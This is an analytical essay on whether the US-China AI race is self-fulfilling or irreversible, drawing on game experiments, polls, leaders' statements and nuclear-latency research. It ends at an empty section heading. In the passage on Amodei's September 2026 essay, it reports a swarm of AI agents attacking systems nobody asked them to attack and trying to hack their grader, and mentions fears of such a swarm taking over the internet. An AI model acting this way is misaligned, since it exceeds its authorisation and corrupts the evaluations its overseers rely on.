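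Other experiments show how hard it is to restore cooperation after it has collapsed. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) asked seven groups of 14 to 16 students to choose a number from 1 to 7 repeatedly. The game was a stag hunt with many players. Everyone earned the most if all chose 7, but players earned less the further their number was above the group's lowest. In all seven groups, the lowest number soon fell to 1. When just two students played together repeatedly, nearly all the pairs eventually chose 7. A race between two governments may therefore be easier to end than one among a dozen companies.

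Brandts and Cooper (2006) tried to reverse such a collapse. They let groups of four fall into low effort and then raised the reward for working together. Effort recovered, and a small increase in the reward worked as well as a large one. When they later cut the reward, effort mostly stayed up. This hysteresis favoured cooperation and suggests that a temporary push, such as a subsidy or a short inspected pause, might end a self-sustaining race. However, the players had no reason to fear one another, and they could see the group's progress after each round.

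Most of these volunteers were students playing for small sums, with no advisers, voters or intelligence agencies, and it is hard to say which way this biases the results. LeVeck and colleagues (2014) had 102 American policymakers and executives, with an average of 21 years' experience, play a game in which one person proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The policymakers and executives rejected low offers more often than students did. Experienced negotiators may therefore be less willing than students to accept an unequal deal, which would matter in a race where one side is ahead.

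### A threshold nobody can locate

Warnings about a point of no return are meant to make people act before they reach it, but whether people do may depend on how precisely they know where it is. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1, and each chip paid every member €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, members could propose a target and make a nonbinding pledge to contribute.

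When everyone knew that the threshold was 150, most groups reached it. If a group was on course for exactly 150, a student who withheld one of the more expensive chips would save €0.95 but lose €15. As in the stag hunt, each student had good reason to contribute if the others did. Groups did about as well when they did not know exactly how large the loss would be.

Cooperation collapsed when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200. Each additional chip then reduced the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to the student who bought it. A €1 chip brought the group €2 in expected benefits, but only €0.20 of that went to the buyer. Uncertainty had turned the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, and pledges did not prevent the collapse in cooperation.

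In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range in which the threshold could fall. With the same payoffs, buying a €1 chip is in a player's own interest only if €15 divided by the width is more than €0.95, so the range must be narrower than about 16 chips. A chip cuts the buyer's expected loss by €1.50 if the threshold is between 145 and 155, but by only €0.75 if it is between 140 and 160. As the theory predicts, groups behaved differently on either side of a dividing line, often avoiding the catastrophe when the uncertainty was small and almost never doing so when it was large.

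This is discouraging for technology races, where nobody can say to within 10 per cent how many tests, chips or dollars would make a race unstoppable. But the acceptable range also depends on what people stand to lose. If the loss were €150 instead of €15, the range could be ten times as wide. A danger as great as human extinction might therefore motivate restraint even if the threshold were very uncertain, if decision-makers believed the danger was real. Milinski and colleagues (2008) showed how much belief matters. In their experiment, groups of six had to collect €120 or risk losing their savings. Five of ten groups succeeded when the risk was 90 per cent, one of ten at 50 per cent and none at 10 per cent.

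A vague warning can still work if one actor is strong enough to change the outcome alone. Miller argues that American fears of nuclear dominoes were a self-defeating prophecy of this kind. Each student in the experiments, by contrast, controlled only a tenth of the chips. When the outcome depends on several rivals, negotiators could agree on a visible line short of the danger, such as the first flight test of a multiple-warhead missile. Crossing that line would need its own penalty, because it would not by itself cause the catastrophe.

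Saying that the point of no return has already passed, as Altman did, has a different effect, because anyone who believed it would have almost no selfish reason left to contribute, whether or not it was true. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, a student who thinks the loss is certain gets back only €0.05 from contributing a €1 chip.

### Messages about the AI race

Few experiments have tested what people do after hearing such claims about AI. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, describes an early experiment with 2,000 Americans. All read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read a short article with one of three messages: a security official's call to stay ahead of China, a warning by Elon Musk that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, or a similar warning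 by Stephen Hawking with an appeal to common humanity.

Only Musk's warning changed the answers, reducing agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27 per cent. None of the articles changed support for cooperating with China. Hawking's similar warning had no clear effect, so the one positive result may not be robust. The experiment also could not isolate the effect of talk of a race, because even the comparison group had read that a race was beginning.

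Pierce Veitch, Scott Claessens and Jim Everett of the University of Kent came closer to testing that. The abstract of their talk is in EASP's *Social Psychology in the Age of AI* (2026), the programme of a meeting of European social psychologists. Their participants were in the United States, Britain and Australia. In two studies with a total of 762 people, messages about the threat from other countries' AI made participants feel more threatened but did not increase their stated support for deregulation. In another study, with 595 people, such messages made participants more tolerant of a government's decision to revoke safety rules and led them to judge its leader more favourably.

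Race talk may therefore weaken opposition without creating much enthusiasm. But Veitch and colleagues' abstract gives no effect sizes, and the effect appeared on less direct measures after the direct question had shown no effect, so the finding needs to be replicated. Messages can plausibly change support for AI rules. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found in a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans that reading about AI's environmental benefits lowered support for regulating it.

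Researchers don't seem to have published an experiment that compares support for a slowdown between people told that the AI race is inevitable and people told that governments could stop it. The closest is a pilot on LessWrong, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, which examined whether imagining a crisis with China is a self-fulfilling prophecy or makes people expect more cooperation. The pilot split 42 participants into two groups, so it could detect only a very large effect.

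Polls give little sign that talk of a race has made American voters want one. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports, from a February 2026 survey of 1,741 registered voters, that voters consistently chose rules for AI even if the United States might lose its lead as a result. In *The AI Safety Majority*, from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 59 to 78 per cent of 1,007 likely voters supported federal oversight of advanced AI, depending on which of eight versions of the question they answered.

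Belief in inevitability may affect people's willingness to try to stop a technology more than it affects their approval of it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away but still dismissed attempts to pause AI as unfeasible. He saw no point in trying to stop the danger, though he had not come to view it more favorably, as Kay's voters did with a likely winner. An experiment would miss this effect if it asked people only what they want, so it should also ask what they think could work.

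## What AI leaders and governments say about the race, and what their words do

Like Senator Blumenthal, many people who build AI have said that nobody can pause it. They published their claims in dated essays, so anyone can check which ones they later changed and why.

### What Altman and Amodei have said

Altman argued in June 2025 that AI's takeoff had already begun, writing that "we are past the event horizon". He pointed to two self-reinforcing processes. Researchers were using AI to speed up AI research, and the value AI created was driving the construction of more data centres to run it. He called the first "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", a term for AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. He predicted that technological progress would keep accelerating, but wrote that society still had to decide on the "broad bounds" within which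 people use AI.

Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's rival Anthropic, has written more about whether anyone could stop or slow AI, and his position has moved.

| Date | On stopping AI | On slowing it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Progress is "inexorable" | Possible if democracies have a lead to spend, otherwise "essentially impossible" |
| January 2026 | "Fundamentally untenable" | Also untenable, if the slowdown is substantial |
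| June 2026 | Not discussed | Binding safety tests now, perhaps stricter rules later |
| September 2026 | Not proposed | "We must slow the pace" |
| November 2026 | "Both infeasible and undesirable" | Necessary, with limits on speed in law |

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei compared AI to a bus that people can steer but not stop. He thought export controls on advanced chips could give the United States a one- or two-year lead over China, and that democracies could use part of that lead to make AI safer. He expected that if both countries reached powerful AI at the same time, their rivalry would rule out any slowdown.

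He was more pessimistic in a January 2026 essay. He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was very simple, and that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian states would carry on because nobody could enforce an agreement. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in the essay he named China as the country most likely to overtake the United States.

By June, Amodei was arguing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the US government should have the power to block dangerous models, much as it can ground unsafe aircraft. He cited Collingridge's dilemma to explain why Anthropic had until then asked for little more than transparency. He still did not ask for a slower pace.

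Three months later he did, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of that time.

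*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) repeated the call to slow down but rejected stopping or pausing. Amodei's reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. These are mostly reasons for not wanting to stop. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely, so he evidently thinks one company can stop and must consider it infeasible to get everyone to stop.

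Amodei thus changed his mind about the pace of AI, but not about whether anyone can halt it. His main argument in January had been China's refusal to slow down, but neither of his reasons in September was that China had become more likely to do so. Instead, the danger had grown. If irreversibility depends on the losses people will accept, his positions are consistent, since the losses from a slowdown could seem unacceptable in January and worth accepting in September. But that would also mean "untenable" was partly a judgement about which losses were acceptable, though he had presented it as a fact about what was possible.

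TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reported that Altman and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, supported the September proposal. Altman's support is hard to reconcile with his prediction 15 months earlier that progress would keep accelerating.

### What Washington has said

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published the same day, called the evidence behind the recommendation "threadbare".

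Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety reporting on his first day back in office in January 2025. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) traces what followed. Six months later, the White House published an AI Action Plan that began, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance". Vice President JD Vance worried that if America paused for safety, it might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI from the People's Republic of China. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it.

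Trump responded to the September 2026 proposals by saying that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. "Whoever wins AI, wins", he said. He was arguing that America should not slow down, not that it could not. But Amodei had written that some forms of coordination among AI companies raise legal problems and need government support, so a president who refuses that support helps make a joint slowdown infeasible.

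### The charge that talk of a race created it

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at Cambridge, warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race carried its own dangers. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) repeated the warning and added that such talk, whether true or not, makes safety precautions and cooperation less likely.

Ó hÉigeartaigh later went further in the essay "The Most Dangerous Fiction", concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes the same argument, that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win and that the real race to AGI is mainly among American companies.

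"When the Chips Are Down", an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, sets out the evidence. Co-author Yi-Ling Liu retold much of it in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Liu dates American fears of losing to 2017, when China's government announced that it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030. The table shows some of the times people used those fears to ask for something.

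| Year | Who warned about China | What they wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Altman, speaking to US intelligence officials | Billions of dollars for OpenAI | One official concluded that it was a sales pitch |
| 2021 | A national commission led by Eric Schmidt, formerly head of Google | More military AI and tighter controls on chip-making equipment | Broad export controls in October 2022 |
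| 2024 | Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety tests | Defeat of the bill | The governor vetoed it |
| 2025 | Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws | Passage of the ban | The House of Representatives passed it, but it did not become law |

The link from talk to policy is clearest for the export controls. Several people who warned about China at the commission or at research institutes later worked on AI policy in the White House. Members of President Biden's staff privately told reporters that their every move was "calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the same shift, from worrying in 2021 and 2022 about anybody misusing AI to worrying about China in particular.

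The argument did not always succeed. The ban failed, and California, New York and Illinois passed laws that require AI companies to be more open about safety. Companies also used the argument to support opposite policies. Anthropic said that beating China required keeping advanced chips from it, while the chip-maker Nvidia said that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Because the argument can support either policy, it cannot by itself explain why a government chose one of them.

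*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines how talk of a race became an argument against regulation. The argument assumes that going faster produces a lasting lead, that rules slow companies down, and that a country with fewer rules ends up safer. Abiri challenges the first assumption by reporting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. This is good evidence that a lead is hard to keep. It also counts against the claim that only one side is racing, since Chinese companies could hardly have narrowed the gap without trying.

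Rendall and colleagues compare the AI industry's lobbying with cases studied by the political scientist Jack Snyder, in which groups with inside information and a narrow interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. Satellites showed that the "missile gap" was a mistake. Analysts can use satellites to count data centres, but not to find out what a government plans to do with them.

### What China says

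China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through industry, raise growth and cope with an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which commits the government to very little. China's top economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government has not pooled the country's computing power, as a state project to build AGI would probably require. Writing in The Wire China in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke likewise found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

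The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, but they have much less money for it. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

These documents are decent evidence of China's declared priorities but weaker evidence of its intentions, because they would omit any secret programme. The Soviet Union, for example, hid its biological weapons programme. China is also short of advanced chips, and may favour practical applications because it has too few to race to AGI. If the government and companies get more chips and still put most of them into ordinary products, the published plans probably reflect China's intentions.

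China's government called the September 2026 proposals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". The foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that confrontation and "malicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Amodei had proposed coordination with China, but wrote in the same essay that a Chinese lead would put the United States and the world in grave danger. In June, The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* had already objected to his plan for an alliance of democracies separated from autocracies by export controls.

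The ministry objected to how Amodei described China, so its statement is weak evidence about whether China would accept a slower pace. The statement did not end contact either, since Amodei later welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### The case that the race is real

A person can accept that many promoters of the race profit from it and still think they are right. Companies lose customers if a rival's model is better, and armies want whatever their enemies might have. These incentives would exist even if nobody used the word "race". The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) accepts that these incentives have produced two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. He finds that only money and physics limit either race.

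On this view, China will invest no matter what Americans say. Anthropic argued in a May 2026 paper that democracies had a large lead in computing power but that Chinese laboratories were close behind in model quality. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, the paper explains this small gap partly by smuggled chips and the use of American chips in foreign data centres. The smuggling suggests that China is competing, although the smugglers may be working for companies that want to sell chatbots rather than for a state that wants superintelligence.

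It is also dangerous to believe in restraint that does not exist. If the United States slowed down because it wrongly thought China was not racing, it would be the lone cooperator in the stag hunt. John Strand, a security expert interviewed by TechRadar, doubted that the calls for a slowdown were sincere but decided that their sincerity hardly mattered, because a slowdown works only if each side believes the other will slow down too. The LessWrong post *China won't win the AI race* sketches an argument that racing is justified if nobody can coordinate. Its writer calls the argument "sloppy" and thinks it leaves out how regrettable such a race would be and how hard everyone should work to get out of it.

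This reply is convincing about the companies, but it shows only that China is a strong competitor, not that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence. The figures can also support a slowdown. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, the Chinese chip-maker Huawei would have only 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. With an advantage that large, the United States might be able to slow down for some time without losing its lead, as Amodei himself suggested in 2025.

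In a June 2026 Brookings discussion, *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, one speaker said that some people on both sides sincerely see a race, but that the race does not drive most American policy.

### Who gains from each claim

Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". His company had received a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a widely read essay in 2024 urging a trillion-dollar effort to beat China. Soon afterwards he launched an investment fund that now manages over $1.5 billion, much of it in energy and chips. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in support of proposals ranging from faster construction of data centres to looser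 copyright rules.

People who call for a slowdown have interests too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the market and preparing to go public when Amodei made his proposals. Karpf thinks that Amodei's concern is genuine but that each proposal would benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants other companies to be legally required to do. A limit on speed could also preserve the companies' ranking at the time it took effect.

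That charge has some merit, but what Anthropic would gain is still unclear. If AI is speeding up its own development, the leader may gain the most from having no limit. Altman's and Musk's support does not prove the plan is neutral, because companies that are behind benefit when the leader slows down. Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and founded xAI the same year.

What speakers give up is a better guide to their sincerity than what they say. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Karpf answers that such evaluators are a weak check unless a government backs them, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". In December 2025 Tarun Chhabra told the Senate on Anthropic's behalf that the company had stopped serving majority Chinese-owned businesses anywhere in the world. This cost it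 sales but kept its models from possible competitors. Chhabra (2025) called access to chips the most important factor the United States could control. Tighter controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals, just as looser ones would help Nvidia.

Critics of race talk have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder also financed some of the institutes whose influence the article describes, and once gave $30 million to OpenAI. China's government has a reason to deny that it is racing, because it is behind and wants the export controls lifted. These interests don't prove any claim false, but a claim that serves the speaker's interests needs independent support.

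### Telling a cause from a report

By Biggs's test, talk of a race is self-fulfilling only if the rivals would have raced less without it. Nobody can directly test how they would have acted in 2025 without the speeches, but some observations would suggest whether they would have raced less.

| Evidence | If the claim causes racing | If it only reports racing |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Rivals speed up after the claim spreads | Rivals were already speeding up |
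| Rivals' internal documents | Officials cite the claim, or policies that came from it | Officials cite other reasons, such as growth or profit |
| After speakers withdraw the claim | The race slows | The race continues |

The last row is the least reliable, because hysteresis could keep a race going after the claim that started it had gone.

The timing suggests that talk about China did not start the race among American companies. They began to compete fiercely after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and according to Transformer, senior officials became preoccupied with AGI only after that release. At most, fear of China has helped the companies avoid rules that might have slowed them.

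Neither government consistently acted first. China's 2017 plan came before the American alarm about it. The $47.5 billion chip fund China announced in 2024 was its third such round in a decade, so that policy also predated the American export controls of 2022. But China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chip-making, after those controls. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes this as a feedback loop in which each side's efforts persuade the other that its fear was justified. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* similarly describes a snowball effect, and Phenomenal World (2025) judges that the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. In these examples China was responding to American actions, and talk mattered because it had helped bring about the controls.

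Rivals can also learn more from a product launch than from any speech. When OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, it revealed little about how it had built the model. Arbel and Tokson argue that the release alone showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a similar model four months later.

The Action Plan of July 2025 allows a more direct check, since its first sentence declared a race. If such declarations were enough to make China race for AGI, China's plans should have begun to change. The main AI+ document, published a month later, did not mention AGI, and the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 included only the cautious phrase about exploring it. By that spring, the declaration had produced no visible Chinese race to AGI. The effect might take longer, though, since five years passed between the first American alarm and the export controls.

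Internal evidence exists mainly for the American side. The private remarks of Biden's officials suggest that they believed in the race and acted on that belief. For China, there is little more than an anecdote from the researcher Samm Sacks, who was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan appeared. She heard a Chinese participant say that its opening line made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. A Chinese government document that cited American statements or controls in deciding to start an AGI programme would be far stronger evidence, but historians may have to wait decades for such papers, as they did for those on MIRVs.

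Speakers have partly withdrawn the claim twice. Some of Trump's advisers do not believe that AGI is near, and one, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea "effectively proven wrong". The administration also loosened the chip controls, which Biden's officials had justified partly by the need to reach AGI first. The loosening is consistent with the belief that AGI was near having sustained the controls, though Nvidia's lobbying could also explain it. American companies kept spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, so their race did not depend on what those advisers believed.

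The second withdrawal came in September 2026, when Amodei, Altman and Musk agreed that the pace should slow. Two months later, Amodei wrote that "everything is happening faster". Two months is a short time, Trump had refused to help, and Amodei had kept the part of his claim about China. But the delay in slowing down fits what Biggs would call a convention more than a self-fulfilling prophecy, since the competitors seem to understand quite well why they are racing.

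## Seven indicators of irreversibility, checked against past races

Statements by Altman and Amodei are weak evidence about whether anyone could stop the AI race, because leaders make such claims in both stoppable and unstoppable races. An observation of any kind supports the claim that a race is irreversible only if it is more likely in an irreversible race than in a fast but reversible one.

### How far an observation should move an estimate

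Suppose someone puts the chance that a race is irreversible at 30 per cent, then learns that investment in it is rising. Suppose also that investment rises in 90 per cent of irreversible races and in 80 per cent of fast races that people could still stop. Out of 100 races, 30 would be irreversible, and investment would be rising in 27 of those and in 56 of the other 70. So 27 of the 83 races with rising investment would be irreversible, which raises the estimate only slightly, to about 33 per cent.

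Now suppose that the leading governments seriously tried to stop, let inspectors verify this, and failed. If such attempts fail in 80 per cent of irreversible races and 20 per cent of stoppable ones, the estimated probability that the race is irreversible rises from 30 to about 63 per cent. A successful attempt would have lowered it to about 10 per cent. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows how often such attempts fail.

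The failure of a half-hearted attempt is much less informative. If such an attempt would fail in 95 per cent of irreversible races and 80 per cent of stoppable ones, its failure raises the estimate only to 34 per cent, about as much as the news about investment did.

Combining weak signals does not help much either. Five independent signals, each as strong as rising investment, would together raise the estimate to 44 per cent. But spending, hiring, construction and product launches tend to rise together, so they are closer to one signal than to four.

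The length of a race is also weaker evidence of irreversibility than it seems. The combined American and Soviet arsenals grew for four decades before they shrank. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) discusses a different kind of irreversibility, the permanent loss of civilisation, but makes a point that applies here too. Failure to recover by some arbitrary date does not prove that recovery will never come, and anyone who claims a permanent loss must explain why the realistic routes to recovery would stay closed.

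### Spending, speed, speeches and resignation

Rising spending shows that people want to continue a race, which they may want even when they could still stop. In 1969, estimates of the cost of fitting American missiles with several independently aimed warheads (MIRVs) ranged from $10 billion to $20 billion, but most of that money was still unspent, and governments can cancel plans.

A faster race leaves less time for a decision, but its speed does not show that a decision would fail, since even the explosive races in Richardson's model can end.

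Leaders may know things that outsiders don't, but their claims are often too vague to check. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) pairs Altman's remark about being past the event horizon with one by Musk, who said four months earlier that "we are on the event horizon of the singularity". Taken literally, the two remarks put the crossing in the first half of 2025, but neither man named an event that anyone could have observed. Leaders' recollections can be unreliable too. In 1974 Kissinger said he wished that in 1969 and 1970 he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs. Krepon replies in his retrospective for Arms Control Wonk that Kissinger and the others had known perfectly well what would follow.

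Public resignation is a poor measure of irreversibility because people can become resigned just from hearing that the race is irreversible. Resignation can still help keep a race going, as in the stag hunt, so it is better treated as a possible cause of irreversibility than as a measure of it.

### What to measure instead

The seven indicators below are drawn from the models and cases already discussed and are not an established scale. Each could give a result that counts against irreversibility.

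| Indicator | What to measure | Points to irreversibility | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Actors and chokepoints | How many actors could build the technology, and whether they all need an input that few suppliers make | Many actors and no shared chokepoint | Few actors, or a chokepoint they all share |
| 2. Detection of cheating | How long others need to notice and respond, against how long a cheat needs to gain an advantage | The cheat gains first | The others can respond first |
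| 3. Reconstitution time | How long it takes to rebuild a capability, against how long others need to notice | An actor could rebuild unnoticed | Others would notice early in the work |
| 4. Rivals' response | What rivals do after one side slows | They carry on or speed up | They slow too |
| 5. Cost of exit | Income, services and military strength lost by stopping | Losses that nobody would accept | Losses that the actors have accepted before |
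| 6. Attempts to stop | Results of attempts with real sacrifices and inspection | Repeated failure | A success that lasts |
| 7. Need for human decisions | Whether work would continue if the people in charge withdrew their approval | It would continue | It would stop |

For the first indicator, counting actors can mislead. Many countries run nuclear power stations, but few can enrich uranium. Russia has more than 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. A chokepoint can also weaken. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States passed a law to ban imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028, and other countries are now considering building their own enrichment plants in case supplies fail.

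Allison and Herzog's published model has a counterpart to the second indicator, the Relative Advantage Index, which subtracts the score for detection from the score for concealment. At zero, a secret nuclear project would have a roughly even chance of discovery. They also count four secret nuclear efforts that have become known since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, but this count excludes any that stayed secret.

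The index leaves out how long the response takes. Suppose a cheat needs 12 months to gain a useful advantage, inspectors need four months to notice, and other governments need six more to act. That leaves two months to spare. If the cheat needs only eight months, the inspectors will still notice after four, but the governments will act two months too late.

Reconstitution time can be hard to establish even for a familiar weapon. The US Air Force says it could put extra warheads back on its land-based missiles if ordered to. The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reports that the time and cost are unclear, partly because some missiles would need different equipment to release several warheads. The Air Force does still fly missiles with multiple test warheads. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Test Launches Unarmed ICBM with Two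 Reentry Vehicles* reports one launch with two, and others with three in 2023 and 2024.

The fourth indicator depends on what one counts. The United States stopped adding land-based missiles in 1968, but it didn't really pause, because it had moved the competition to warheads. The Soviet Union kept adding missiles, but since there was no real American pause to ignore, this doesn't show that it would never slow down. Kieninger cites a White House letter of June 1972 that estimated the United States would have about 5,900 warheads on the 1,710 missiles allowed by the new arms agreement. The agreement allowed the Soviet Union 2,347 missiles, and the letter put its warheads at 3,700.

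One indicator is how hard it would be to give up the technology, which can be measured by testing whether people could still do the work without it. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how societies lose skills that they hand over to AI, and recommends regular practice without it, like fire drills. It estimates that a society would need centuries to recover from a decade of delegation, but this figure comes from the model, not from observation, and seems far too high. American engineers relearned how to make Fogbank, a warhead material, in years. A drill would give better evidence because it would show how much output falls when the machines are off.

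An attempt to stop should count under the sixth indicator only if somebody gives something up. *US tests nuclear-capable missile before Trump, Xi, Putin summit* (Cook, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the White House said a meeting between Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin would touch on limits to nuclear weapons. A conversation that produced no limits would be weak evidence about whether limits are possible.

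For the seventh indicator, *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) suggests measuring the share of actions that AI tools start and how often people override them. A low override rate could mean that people have stopped checking or that the tools are usually right. Field, Douglas and Krueger's *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers what evidence would change their minds about AI that automates AI research. They most often named coding ability, including how long a system can work alone. That measures whether the work could continue without people, but not whether people could stop it. Ordering a halt and checking what keeps running would test that directly.

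### Fifteen ways to lose the option

The closest published set of indicators for AI is in *The Closing Window* (2026), by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It lists 15 developments that could take away governments' option of restraining AI, grouped under loss of control over hardware, weakening limits on training, dangerous models, and politics. Barnett rates five of them almost impossible to reverse, six difficult and four reversible, and marks which ones cause or worsen others. Those links help prevent counting one development several times.

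Several entries in Barnett's list match the seven indicators, including untracked chips, refusal of inspections and dependence on AI. But the list has no entry for what happened when somebody tried to stop. It also includes only ways to lose the option to stop, with no signs that the option is secure. This suits a list meant for prevention, but makes it less useful for testing a claim that the option is already gone.

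Barnett also argues that no reliable indicators precede a point of no return, so governments should act early. I think this is right about the exact moment, which nobody could have named for MIRVs either. But the indicators can be useful even so, because a government that cannot identify that moment can still find out whether its inspectors are getting slower or its suppliers more numerous.

### Lessons from measuring nuclear latency

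Researchers have tried since the 1970s to measure nuclear latency, or how quickly a state could build a bomb if it chose to. Sagan's *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (2010) reviews these attempts and finds most of them misleading.

In 1984 Stephen Meyer scored states on ten signs of industrial capacity. He had no direct count of nuclear engineers or explosives experts, so he took three years of running a research reactor as a sign that a state had the engineers, and the manufacture of cars, radios and televisions as a sign that it had the explosives experts. He found 34 states capable of building nuclear weapons in 1982. Richard Stoll updated the data and found 48 in 1992, partly because he assumed that any state could buy uranium. North Korea was not among the 48, although it had already removed fuel containing plutonium from its reactor. A later index by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik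 Gartzke ranked Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea in 2001, five years before North Korea tested a bomb.

All three measures included things that are easy to count but left out the chokepoint, a supply of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) looked instead for plants that can produce these materials. They found that 31 countries had developed the capacity by 2012 and only ten of them went on to build nuclear weapons. These are not the same 31 states that Bleek counted as having explored the nuclear option, since some countries enrich uranium only for power stations.

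Other researchers estimated how long a state would need to build a bomb. In 1977 Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues judged that nine states could do it within a year and 15 more within four years. Only South Africa, Pakistan and Israel, of those 24, ever built one, and Israel probably had one already. They put North Korea in the remaining group, which they expected to need at least six years. Sagan calls their warning "a kind of self-denying prophecy", because it helped bring about tighter controls. In 2006 Robert Harney and colleagues broke a uranium bomb project into 196 tasks and estimated that the first six bombs would take about six and a half years, or five in a crash programme.

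Such estimates assume that a government has a clear goal. In the 1960s President Gamal Abdel Nasser gave Egypt's nuclear programme little money, partly because an ally of his main rival ran it. Sagan therefore doubts that any single measure of latency can work. In the *Nuclear Weapons Latency* project, researchers at Texas A&M University tried to solve the problem by including a state's motivation in their estimate of how long it would need to build a bomb. But a skilled state with no interest in a bomb could then get the same estimate as an eager state with no reactor, even though the two call for different policies.

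A state may also build much less than it could. Open Nuclear Network (2026) notes that American production of bomb material exceeded what the military needed, so estimates of North Korea's arsenal based only on its bomb material may be too high.

Some of the exaggeration came from people who repeated the numbers. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, said that by some estimates 40 or more countries knew how to make nuclear weapons, and he worried about what would follow if they had the material. The next year Greenpeace left out that condition and cited him as admitting that 35 to 40 countries could build them "in several months", which turned his warning into something close to a claim of inevitability.

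### The indicators applied to four past cases

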